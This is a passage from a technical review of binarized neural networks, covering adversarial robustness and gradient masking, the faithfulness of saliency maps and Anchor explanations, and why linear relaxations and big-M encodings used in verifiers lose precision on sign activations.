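The best-known account of how input errors spread is Lin, Gan and Han's *Defensive Quantization* (2019). They rounded networks' activations to a few bits and attacked the networks with adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. Rounding to 5 bits barely changed accuracy on clean images, but under attack it lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points for VGG-16 and 9 for a Wide ResNet, compared with the unrounded versions.

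To find out why, Lin and colleagues attacked 128 images by changing each pixel by no more than a set limit, which ranged from 1 to 8 levels out of 255. They then compared the first layer's outputs for the clean and attacked images. Rounding to 3 bits brought the outputs closer together when the limit was small, but pushed them further apart when it exceeded about 3 levels. The relative difference also grew from layer to layer, and it grew faster with fewer bits. They conclude that a small change to the image grows as it passes through the network, until it is large enough that rounding increases it further.

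Rounding alone does not explain the result for small changes. If activations were spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, rounding would increase the mean squared difference even for tiny changes, because the few values that cross a boundary move a full step, as with the sign activation. But the networks used the ReLU6 activation, which sets all negative values to zero, so many activations were probably well inside the lowest step, where small changes have no effect. A sign activation has its one boundary in the middle of the range, so it may have no such safe zone unless training creates one.

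As a remedy, Lin and colleagues penalised weight matrices that enlarge differences. For the Wide ResNet with one-bit activations, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 9.0 to as much as 51.3 per cent, slightly above the 49.1 per cent of the unrounded network trained with the same penalty. But without the penalty, the one-bit network classified only 42.0 per cent of clean images correctly, so it was a poor baseline. It also used two-level ReLU6 activations rather than signs, so these results are only indirect evidence about binary networks.

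Widdicombe and Julier (2021), in *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks*, suggest that the same amplification explains why binary networks' saliency maps deteriorated when they added more than about 2 to 6 per cent noise to the images. The usual recommended noise level is 10 to 20 per cent. They judged the maps by eye, and the maps depend on surrogate gradients, so the deterioration shows little about how often the neurons switched.

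In *ARBiBench*, the broadest comparison of actual binary networks, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 in full precision and with seven binarisation methods, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran four white-box attacks, which use the network's weights and gradients, and six black-box attacks, which do not. Their robustness score is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images, averaged over several attacks.

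| Attacks | CIFAR-10: full precision | CIFAR-10: binary | ImageNet: full precision | ImageNet: binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 32.2% | 6.1–20.8% | 14.2% | 27.1–50.5% |
| Black-box, using scores | 27.9% | 24.1–32.6% | 10.9% | 19.5–21.7% |
| Black-box, using only the predicted class | 50.7% | 73.3–78.1% | 64.4% | 73.1–77.6% |

Under white-box attacks, all seven binary networks were less robust than the full-precision network on CIFAR-10 but more robust on ImageNet. However, the ImageNet attacks were much weaker. Zhao and colleagues say they reduced the largest pixel change from 0.03 to 0.003 because the binary networks' accuracy fell to zero at 0.03, although the caption of their results still gives 0.03.

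The CIFAR-10 result is more trustworthy than the ImageNet one. Misleading surrogate gradients can make binary networks look better than they are, which could explain the ImageNet result but not why they did worse on CIFAR-10.

Zhao and colleagues' figures don't quite support their claim that binary networks are consistently more robust to black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, five of the seven binary networks were slightly less robust than the full-precision network against attacks that use the network's output scores. Much of the binary networks' advantage against attacks that use only the predicted class comes from one method, the evolutionary attack. The full-precision network was the most robust on ImageNet against the other method of that type.

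To find the cause of the reversal, they built a ten-class version of ImageNet and varied one factor at a time, using a single white-box attack. With 6,000 images per class, the full-precision network was more robust. As the number fell towards 1,200, the binary network became more robust. Narrowing both networks had a similar effect, and at one-eighth of the original width the binary network was again more robust. Changing the image resolution did not alter the order. The architecture and the binarisation method were the same throughout, so sign activations alone do not determine whether a binary network is more or less robust than its full-precision counterpart.

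## Whether surrogate gradients find the inputs that matter

White-box attacks on binary networks usually use a surrogate gradient to search for adversarial inputs, so accuracy under attack depends on both the network and how well that gradient guides the search. A saliency map made from the same gradient could highlight the wrong pixels, and that error is harder to notice.

### The gradient of the exclusive-or network

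The output sum of the exclusive-or network is −h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = Sign(x₂ − x₁) and h₂ = Sign(x₁ − x₂). Let g(a) be the surrogate derivative at pre-activation a, which is 1 if a lies between −1 and 1 and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the surrogate gradient with respect to x₂ is

−g(x₂ − x₁) + g(x₁ − x₂)

and the gradient with respect to x₁ is the same with the signs reversed.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden sums | Surrogate derivatives | Surrogate gradient | Prediction → after flipping either input |
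|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | (0, 0) | −1 → +1 |
| (−1, +1) | +2, −2 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | +1 → −1 |
| (+1, −1) | −2, +2 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | +1 → −1 |
| (+1, +1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | (0, 0) | −1 → +1 |

When the inputs are equal, both neurons pass a gradient back but the two contributions cancel, and when the inputs differ, both neurons block the gradient. Any other surrogate that has the same value at a and −a, such as the derivative of tanh, also gives zero for every input, because the two hidden sums are always negatives of each other.

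The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every feature by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Here the gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. If the features can take real values, random noise works better. The network outputs −1 only on the line x₁ = x₂, so almost any random change to (−1, −1) reverses the prediction.

The cancellation comes from the symmetry of this network. Suppose instead that both hidden neurons have weights (+1, +1), with thresholds of 1.5 and −1.5, and that their output weights are −1 and +1. The output sum is then 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are equal, so an output threshold of 1 gives exclusive-or again. The surrogate gradient of the sum is now (1, 1) at (−1, −1) and (−1, −1) at (+1, +1), which correctly shows that flipping either input raises the sum. It is still (0, 0) when the inputs differ.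 Exact cancellation is unlikely in a large network, so we have to measure how often the gradient misleads a search there.

### Attacks as a test with a known answer

An attack is a good test of a gradient, because running the real network on the changed input shows whether the prediction changes. Three numbers describe the outcome for a set of test images: the accuracy on clean images, the accuracy under attack, and the exact robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Accuracy under attack can't be lower than exact robust accuracy, because an image counts as correct when the attack fails, even if another permitted change would fool the network.

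Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack fools it on 30 of those 90, but an exact verifier shows that 60 are vulnerable. Because the attack found only half of the vulnerable images, it gives an accuracy under attack of 60 per cent, when the exact figure is 30 per cent.

Researchers without a verifier look for signs of gradient masking, where a network looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. An attack that ignores the gradient shouldn't do better than one that uses it, and extra steps should make an attack stronger. If either expectation fails, the gradients are probably masked. The attack could still be missing adversarial examples even if both hold.

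### Oversized scores and jagged gradients

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa ran this kind of comparison on handwritten digits in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017). They attacked each network with FGSM, letting every pixel change by up to 0.3 of its range. One version used the network's own gradient, and the other used the gradient of a substitute, a small ordinary network trained to imitate the target's answers, starting from only 150 images. All the networks in the table had a real-valued first layer with 256 filters.

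| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked with its own gradient | Attacked through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 17% | 73% |
| Plain binary | 97.7% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with a learned scaling factor | 98.8% | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network looks by far the most robust of the three when the attack uses its own gradient, but it is the least robust when the attack uses the substitute's gradient. For the other two networks, the attack that uses their own gradient is stronger, as expected.

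Galloway and colleagues suspect that the masking has two causes. One is that the class scores are too large. The usual training loss converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and the loss's derivative with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the correct one. With two classes and a lead of m for the correct class, both derivatives are about e⁻ᵐ in size. In one comparison, the plain binary network's scores were about four times as large as those of the other networks. Multiplying a lead of 30 by four reduces the derivative from about 10⁻¹³ to about 10⁻⁵², which a 32-bit floating-point number rounds to zero, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. The learned scaling factor, which shrinks the hidden activations, removed almost all of the apparent robustness.

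The other effect is jagged gradients. Galloway and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute the logical "and" of two inputs. Each network had three hidden layers, and only the middle one was binary. The networks learned a reasonable decision boundary, but the surrogate derivative with respect to an input had sharp edges and peaks. When they doubled the number of hidden neurons, the derivative became almost useless. A saliency map built from that derivative would have picked out two regions, with poor information about direction, and would have been no better than guessing elsewhere.

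They also tried drawing the weights of one layer at random each time the network ran. Against 100 steps of a strong iterative attack, one such network with 64 filters kept 71 per cent accuracy, while nearly all the full-precision networks fell to zero. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 38 per cent. Each step attacks a slightly different network, so the gradients keep changing direction. Under the substitute attack, after the same adversarial training, networks with random weights kept 56 to 78 per cent accuracy, while scaled binary networks with fixed weights kept 95 to 96 per cent. Much of the benefit of random weights therefore seems to have come from disrupting the attack's gradients.

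### Repairing the gradient with one number

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested how much of the masking comes from oversized scores. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and moves the image back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10, they allowed 20 steps and a change of up to 8 per pixel on the 0–255 scale. They then repeated the attack with every class score multiplied by a positive number β before the softmax, which doesn't change the order of the scores or the prediction. With β = 0.05, for example, a lead of 120 becomes 6, and the derivative is about 0.0025 instead of zero.

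One of their two methods for choosing β looks at the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. It picks the β that brings the average singular value of this matrix (a measure of how much the matrix stretches a change) to 1. If necessary, it then adjusts β to keep the probability of the correct class at least 1 per cent below certainty. These are the accuracies under attack with this method:

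| Network | Ordinary PGD | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights only | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, fully binary | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights only | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, fully binary | 78.01% | 0.01% |

Rescaling doesn't change the surrogate used to pass gradients back through the sign activations. So in the fully binary VGG-16, the apparent robustness of 78 per cent came from the softmax, and the surrogate was good enough to find an adversarial example for almost every image. This supports the use of surrogate gradients, but the test was easy. Nobody had trained these networks to resist attacks, and with changes of 8 levels nearly every image probably has many adversarial examples, so a rough gradient direction is enough to find one.

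Another reason Gupta and Ajanthan give for blaming vanishing gradients rather than jagged ones is that binary networks can learn from scratch. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because a gradient can be good enough for training and still be wrong for a particular image.

Their comparisons with attacks that don't use the target's gradient gave mixed results. An attack transferred from a full-precision network beat PGD on the binary networks, a clear sign of masking. They also ran Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights only, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 0.41 per cent, while ordinary PGD reduced it to 26.98 per cent. On the fully binary one, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 21.45 per cent and PGD to 8.57 per cent, so Square Attack alone would not have exposed the masking there.

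Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in binary networks trained on ImageNet, where ordinary PGD attacks succeeded every time. Most such networks keep real-valued first and last layers and scale the activations in between. The finding makes masking a less likely explanation for the high white-box robustness that Zhao and colleagues measured on ImageNet, although the two studies used different networks.

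### Searching without a gradient

In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) asked how far a gradient attack falls short of the best possible attack. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then maximises the score of the second-placed class minus that of the predicted class. If the solver finishes, no permitted change to the image can produce a larger difference than the one it found.

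It often doesn't finish. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.01, the solver needed 27 seconds per image on average. With 200 neurons per layer it needed 777 seconds, and most runs with larger changes reached the time limit. So Khalil and colleagues built a faster search, IProp, which works backwards through the real network:

1. Work out which outputs of the last hidden layer would favour the target class most.
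2. Choose a small random group of neurons that don't yet have these outputs, at first 5 per cent of the layer.
3. Find outputs of the layer before that would switch as many of the chosen neurons as possible while preserving those that are already right. Repeat this for each earlier layer.
4. Find a permitted change to the pixels that comes closest to producing the required outputs in the first hidden layer.
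5. Run the network on the changed image, keep the change if it raises the target's score relative to the predicted class, and start again from step 2.

In tests on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, IProp changed more predictions than repeated FGSM steps for nearly every network and size of change. The networks were fully connected, with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons. On small networks with small changes, IProp came close to the exact optimum. FGSM made little further progress after the first 30 seconds, although better attacks existed.

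The surrogate for the sign activations seems to cause this result. Oversized scores shouldn't explain it, because the FGSM that Khalil and colleagues describe follows the gradient of the difference between two class scores and involves no softmax. They illustrate the problem by varying a single input to a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. The real network's scores change quite differently from those of the clipped-line network that supplies the gradient, and the order of the two classes differs between the networks.

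The surrogate gradient still helped, however. IProp could succeed considerably more often when it started from a change that FGSM had found in five seconds than when it started from the original image. This suggests that the gradient often leads the search to a promising region but can't find an adversarial example there, and that this limitation matters most when the permitted change is small and adversarial examples are rare.

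### Gradient attacks against an exact verifier

Jia and Rinard could measure the shortfall directly, because their verifier gives the exact robust accuracy. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial examples, allowing pixel changes of up to 8/255. With the clipped straight-through estimator, the trained network kept 22.79 per cent accuracy under attack. Its exact robust accuracy was 11.13 per cent, so the attack had missed adversarial inputs for about half of the images that seemed robust.

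Training against an attack can itself produce such a gap. The loss falls whenever the attack fails, whether no adversarial example exists or the gradient merely misses it. Jia and Rinard's remedy is a surrogate that makes the attack stronger, which they call adaptive gradient cancelling. If r is a neuron's normalised pre-activation, the gradient that arrives from the later layers is multiplied by

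1 − tanh²(αr)

This factor never reaches zero, unlike the clipped estimator's derivative, and α controls how quickly it falls. At r = 1.5, the factor is 0.49 for α = 0.6, 0.18 for α = 1 and 0.0005 for α = 3. At the start of each pass through the training data, the program tries values of α from 0.6 to 3.0 and keeps the one that gives PGD the highest success rate on a sample of training images. All neurons share the same α.

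The choice of surrogate affects an attack's success even when the network stays the same. On a smaller network, replacing the clipped estimator with the derivative of tanh raised PGD's success rate from 19.82 to 23.25 per cent. The table compares larger networks, each trained and attacked with the surrogate named in its column. For the last column, Jia and Rinard also used their verifier in the final ten passes to supply adversarial examples for images on which PGD had failed. The bottom row is calculated from the other three.

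| | Clipped | tanh | Adaptive | Adaptive, plus verifier's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 35.42% | 38.79% | 35.17% | 35.00% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 22.79% | 24.98% | 24.69% | 26.41% |
| Exact robust accuracy | 11.13% | 14.70% | 20.08% | 22.55% |
| Share of vulnerable images that PGD found | 52% | 57% | 69% | 69% |

The third network is nearly twice as robust as the first, but the first three look about equally robust from the PGD figures alone. The verifier's examples narrowed the gap further because fewer images were vulnerable, but PGD still found the same share of those that were. Each column comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

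The largest gaps appear when the attack is stronger than the one used in training. Jia and Rinard trained a digit network against changes of up to 0.1 and tested it with changes of up to 0.3. Its accuracy was 86.98 per cent under PGD, but its exact accuracy was 40.14 per cent, so PGD found fewer than one in five of the vulnerable images.

PGD can also rank networks in the wrong order. At a change of 0.1, this network scored 95.47 per cent under PGD, and another, trained against changes of 0.3, scored 94.82 per cent. The exact figures were 91.68 and 93.71 per cent, so the network with the lower PGD score was more robust.

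Binarisation does not explain all of this. Jia and Rinard list results by Xiao and colleagues for real-valued networks with the same architectures, which we can use to calculate the same share for the smaller networks. The ranges allow for images on which the real-valued verifier ran out of time.

| Dataset and largest change | Share found, binary | Share found, real-valued |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 49% | 82–83% |
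| MNIST, 0.3 | 49% | 32–34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63% | 74–84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70% | 68–77% |

PGD misses many adversarial examples even with a true gradient. It found a clearly smaller share of them on the binary networks than on the real-valued ones in two of the four cases, a larger share in one and about the same share in the other. The comparison is rough because the real-valued results come from a different study, which may have used a different number of attack steps. Still, with a well-chosen surrogate, a gradient attack doesn't seem to be consistently much worse on a binary network than on an ordinary one. Binary networks have the advantage that a verifier can quickly measure how much the attack missed.

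### Saliency maps of binary networks

Saliency maps are harder to test because they don't produce an input to run through the network. Widdicombe and Julier compared the maps that three methods produced for five full-precision networks and five binary ones, all trained on ImageNet.

Maps of the plain pixel gradients, computed with a surrogate, looked much the same for the binary networks as for the ordinary ones.

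SmoothGrad averages such maps over several noisy copies of the image to make them clearer. Noise of 2 to 6 per cent suited the binary networks, but at 20 per cent SmoothGrad often made their maps less clear. At 50 per cent, their maps were almost random, while the full-precision networks' maps still vaguely showed the object's shape.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where a pattern occurs in the image. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. QuickNet was the only binary network whose maps consistently highlighted the object. For several others, the maps highlighted mostly background, and one map was completely blank.

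The surrogate may have little to do with this failure. If the last convolution feeds a real-valued output layer directly, the gradient Grad-CAM uses passes through no sign activation and is exact. Widdicombe and Julier found that some maps looked more normal when they kept the negative values and inverted the result. They suggest that setting negative values to zero may discard useful information, or that binary networks may store information about place and class differently. They say they can't tell which part of the networks is responsible.

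The study is a useful warning, but it can't establish much more. It judged the maps by eye and showed only a few images. No binary network had a full-precision counterpart with the same architecture, so any difference could come from the architecture rather than the binarisation. If these networks follow the usual ImageNet design, they are also only partly binary.

### Whether a plausible map is faithful

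Two maps can look alike without either being faithful to its network. Widdicombe and Julier cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some methods produce much the same map even when the network's parameters are randomised. Such a map may look like the object only because it traces edges in the image. Widdicombe and Julier chose their three methods because these had passed that check, but passing shows only that a map depends on the parameters, not that it represents them correctly.

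A common test of faithfulness removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how fast the predicted probability falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies it to 200 images and an ordinary network. The probability during removal averaged 0.081 when pixels were removed in Grad-CAM order and 0.211 when they were removed at random, so the maps did contain real information. The paper also compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fitted the fingers more tightly but were less faithful. When the network was given only the regions that the Grad-CAM++ maps highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average, because it also relied on the surroundings.

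*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Rogers and colleagues in which quantised networks gave more compact heat maps than full-precision ones. Compactness alone doesn't show whether those maps were more accurate, though a neater map could easily be mistaken for a better one.

Rabbi and colleagues rounded the weights, but not the activations, of five image classifiers to 8 or 4 bits without retraining, and measured how well the new maps correlated with the originals. The table shows the average correlation for three of the networks, where 1 is a perfect match.

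| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

LIME uses only the network's outputs, so a poor gradient can't explain why its maps changed. The architecture mattered more than the number of bits, which is another reason for caution when comparing binary networks with full-precision ones of a different design. But these figures measure only how much the maps changed, and a faithful map should change if rounding altered what the network relies on. The experiment also didn't come close to one-bit weights and sign activations.

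*NObSP* (2026) warns that no single faithfulness score is neutral between families of methods. Its example is that removing individual pixels doesn't suit maps that highlight whole regions. Another problem is that one popular score, the correlation between each feature's rating and the change in prediction when that feature is removed, can't distinguish the useless surrogate gradient (0, 0) from the correct Shapley values (½, ½) on the exclusive-or network. Both rate the two features equally, so the correlation is undefined for both.

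It is better to test attribution methods where the right answer is known in advance. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests them in artificial settings where the relevant pixels are known, and counts how many of those pixels a map finds and how many irrelevant ones it marks. Similar tests are possible on a trained binary network without an artificial task, because a program can check logical claims about the network's decisions.

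### Checking explanations by counting

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, examined Anchor, a successor to LIME that explains a decision with a rule such as "white and male". The rule's precision is the share of inputs matching it that get the same prediction. In the exclusive-or network, the rule "x₁ = −1" has a precision of ½ as an explanation of the prediction for (−1, +1), but a precision of 1 as an explanation of why hidden neuron 1 outputs +1.

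Anchor estimates the precision from samples and needs no gradient. Narodytska and colleagues instead wrote the network, the rule and the set of valid inputs as one Boolean formula. They then counted the inputs that satisfy it, as Baluta and colleagues do:

precision = (inputs that match the rule and get the same prediction) / (inputs that match the rule)

They trained small binary networks with three hidden blocks and about 25 neurons per layer on three datasets, covering income, loans and repeat offending, and explained 300 decisions for each. Anchor's reported precision averaged over 0.99 on all three. The precision they found by counting differed from the reported figure by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for repeat offending and 0.34 for income. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the differences fell to 0.08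 for loans, 0.21 for repeat offending and 0.20 for income.

Exact counting was too slow even for these networks, so Narodytska and colleagues used approximate counts. With their settings, each count is guaranteed only to within a factor of 1.8, so the ratio of two counts could be off by a factor of more than 3. That guarantee is too loose to confirm a difference of 0.34. They rely on earlier measurements with a typical error of about 4 per cent, and report similar accuracy in their own preliminary tests, so the differences are probably real.

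These results give equal weight to every combination of features, however unrealistic, as Baluta and colleagues' counts do. Anchor instead builds its samples from values in the dataset. The results show that Anchor's rules are far from guarantees over all possible inputs, but some of the difference may come from the choice of inputs rather than from bad estimates.

Not every such test needs a binary network. Narodytska and colleagues note that when all combinations are valid, random sampling can measure the precision efficiently, and that would work for any classifier. The formula becomes useful when valid inputs must satisfy further conditions that make sampling hard.

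Later tools improve the counting. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a counter that handles binary neurons directly, without expanding them into many clauses, and produces a certificate that a separate program can check. Narodytska and colleagues suggested translating the network into a binary decision diagram to get exact counts, and Zhang and colleagues later did this.

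*A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) shows why using a logical method doesn't settle which explanation is right. It compares logical explanations with SHAP values for binary networks that recognise digits, notes that the two may differ greatly for the same image, and prefers the logical ones because they look simpler and clearer. However, the SAT solver works on a random forest of ten decision trees, trained to imitate the network near that image, rather than on the binary network itself. The logical explanations are exact for the forest, but their accuracy for the network depends on how closely the forest imitates it.

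## Why verifiers built for real-valued networks lose precision on sign activations

Most verifiers for real-valued networks bound how much each neuron's output could change and pass these bounds forward layer by layer. This works well when a small change in a neuron's pre-activation causes only a small change in its output, as with ReLU. It loses precision on sign activations because their output can jump from −1 to +1 after an arbitrarily small change in the pre-activation.

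### Bounding, relaxing and splitting

Let s be a neuron's pre-activation measured from its threshold, so that the neuron switches at s = 0. A conventional verifier handles a robustness query in these steps:

1. It bounds each neuron's s. If a neuron adds two inputs that each lie between −0.1 and 0.3, for example, s lies between −0.2 and 0.6.
2. It replaces each activation function with a relaxation made of straight lines, which turns the network into a set of linear inequalities. A linear-programming (LP) solver can then quickly find the largest lead that a wrong class could have. If even that lead is negative, the network is robust, because the relaxation contains everything the network can do.
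3. If the lead is positive, the relaxation may simply be too loose. The verifier then picks a neuron that could fall on either side of its threshold and treats s < 0 and s ≥ 0 as separate cases. In each case the activation is a single straight line, so that neuron needs no relaxation.

Repeated splitting makes the method exact, but 100 undecided neurons can produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies this worst case for binary networks. In practice, the running time depends on how many cases the relaxation rules out early.

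### How loose the two relaxations are

An LP solver needs a convex relaxation, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and let f be the neuron's output. The tightest convex relaxation of ReLU is a triangle:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ s, f ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

For the sign activation, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, give the tightest one, a trapezoid:

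−1 ≤ f ≤ 1, f ≤ 1 − 2s/l, f ≥ 2s/u − 1

Now let s range from −w to w. Both relaxations have their largest vertical gap at s = 0. For ReLU, f can lie anywhere between 0 and w/2 there, so the gap is w/2. For sign, f can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, so the gap is 2 regardless of w.

| Range of s | Largest gap, ReLU | Largest gap, sign |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
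| −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2 |

Likewise, the average gap over the range is w/4 for ReLU and always 1 for sign. The sign relaxation doesn't tighten as the range shrinks, though it isn't looser than ReLU's for every range, as the first row shows.

If a verifier keeps only the lowest and highest possible output of each neuron, a sign neuron's output is known exactly when s can't cross zero, and otherwise it could be either −1 or +1. The trapezoid keeps a little more information because it links f to s, but it can still be loose. Suppose s = 3 on the unchanged image and the permitted changes can move s by up to 6 either way. Then u = 9, and the trapezoid allows f to be as low as 2 × 3/9 − 1 = −1/3 even when the image doesn't change. If the changes can move s by only 2, f is always +1.

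Amir and colleagues illustrate the trapezoid with a network that has one input x between −1 and 1. Two sign neurons take the signs of 3x + 1 and −4x + 2, and the network adds their outputs. The true minimum is 0, because the first neuron outputs −1 only when x is below −1/3 and the second only when x is above 1/2. Bounding each neuron separately gives a minimum of −2, and the trapezoids give −8/9.

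Narrowing the range of x often improves the bound very little unless it fixes a neuron's output. If we lower the upper end of the range from 1 to 0.6, the trapezoids still give a bound of −8/9. Lowering it to 0.5 fixes the second neuron's output at +1, and the bound jumps to 0, which is exact. If we instead raise the lower end from −1 to −0.6, the bound improves only to −0.75.

### How the loss grows through the layers

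In a digit-classification network with 784 pixels scaled from −1 to +1 and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, changing every pixel by one grey level out of 255 can move a first-layer pre-activation by up to 784 × 2/255, or about 6. With random weights and nearly black-and-white images, pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 28, so the signs of roughly 87 first-layer neurons (17 per cent) are undecided.

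Each second-layer neuron adds 500 first-layer outputs. The 413 settled outputs contribute a sum with a standard deviation of about 20, while the 87 undecided ones could contribute anything from −87 to +87. Nearly every second-layer neuron is therefore undecided too, even though no single image would switch all 87 outputs in the worst direction for every second-layer neuron at once.

Bounds computed separately for each neuron also widen quickly in ReLU networks, but the linear relaxation can recover much of the lost precision. A ReLU neuron that is certainly on passes its input through exactly, and one whose input range barely crosses zero has only a small gap between its upper and lower linear bounds.

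Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) tested the LP relaxation on trained networks of this shape in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*. On a network with 34 per cent of its weights at zero, the relaxation proved robustness to changes of up to one grey level per pixel for 1 of 100 images. An exact solver, with ten minutes per image, proved it for 50.

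### Big-M constraints

The exact solver in that comparison uses mixed-integer programming, as Khalil and colleagues did to find the best possible attack. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, describe a sign neuron with one whole-number variable, β:

- s ≥ lβ
- s ≤ u(1 − β)
- f = 1 − 2β
- β is 0 or 1

If β = 0, the constraints become 0 ≤ s ≤ u and f = +1. If β = 1, they become l ≤ s ≤ 0 and f = −1. These are big-M constraints, named after the constant M that is usually chosen large enough to make an inequality redundant, and here l and u serve as that constant.

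The solver starts by letting β take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating β from the constraints then gives exactly the trapezoid. (Yang and colleagues call this encoding looser than their own linear one, but the constraints that Lazarus and Kochenderfer print relax to the same shape.)

Fractional values of β don't correspond to anything in the real network. For example, a neuron with 100 undecided inputs and a threshold of zero has l = −100 and u = 100. If 60 inputs match their weights, s = 20 and the real output is +1. The relaxed constraints allow any β from 0 to 0.8, and therefore any output from −0.6 to +1.

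Setting β to ½ loses even more precision. This value satisfies the constraints whenever s is between −50 and 50 (25 to 75 of the inputs match), and it makes the output 0. If every neuron in a layer outputs 0 and the thresholds are zero, every pre-activation in the next layer is also 0, and the neurons there can take any outputs. The linear program can then set those outputs to whatever most favours a wrong class. To rule this out, the solver has to split on β for one neuron after another.

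Even after splitting, the constraints also allow both β = 0 and β = 1 at s = 0, because a linear program cannot express the strict inequality s < 0. In the exclusive-or network, both hidden pre-activations are zero when the inputs are equal. A solver could therefore set both hidden outputs to −1 and report an output sum of +2, which the network never produces.

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) avoids this by using the fact that the sums are whole numbers. The hidden pre-activations of the exclusive-or network can only be −2, 0 or 2, so a neuron that is off must have s ≤ −2. The relaxation shrinks to a triangle whose lower edge is f ≥ s/2. Since the two pre-activations are s and −s, the two hidden outputs add up to at least s/2 − s/2 = 0. The output sum is therefore at most 0, and the linear program proves this without splitting.

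This gain shrinks as neurons have more inputs. For a neuron with 100 undecided inputs and a threshold of zero, the corrected relaxation allows outputs down to −0.96 at s = 0, instead of −1.

Considering all of a neuron's inputs at once, instead of only their sum, can also tighten the relaxation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, a paper on ReLU networks, reports that this approach is significantly stronger than the usual relaxation. Han and Gómez (2021) derived the corresponding inequalities for sign neurons in *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks*. When Kim and Luedtke added these inequalities to their program, it solved 370 of 445 queries instead of 376 and took longer on average. One reason may be that the inequalities don't help with the solution where every input is 0. For the neuron with 100 inputs, they still allow outputs down to −0.96.

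Some solvers accept indicator constraints of the form "if β = 1, then s must be below the threshold", so the user doesn't have to choose M. But a linear relaxation still has to drop the condition or replace it with something like a big-M constraint. *Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) uses indicator constraints to pass networks with a few activation levels to Gurobi, a commercial solver, but its tool produced its best results with a SAT-based solver.

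### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Amir and colleagues extended Reluplex, one of the two techniques that Tarraf and colleagues criticise by name. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) method that combines a search over cases with a solver for linear constraints. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, repairs any neuron whose output doesn't match its pre-activation, and repeats. If this doesn't converge, it splits the problem into cases for one neuron.

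The extension needs only a few new rules. The solver repairs a sign neuron by setting its output to −1 or +1 according to the sign of its input s. It splits on the neuron by considering the case s ≥ 0 with output +1 and the case s ≤ −ε with output −1, where ε is a small constant used to approximate the strict inequality s < 0.

Having only two possible outputs also helps the solver. If it can show that a neuron's output is above −1, even by only 0.1, then the output must be +1 and s ≥ 0. A partial bound on a ReLU neuron's output does not determine its exact value in this way.

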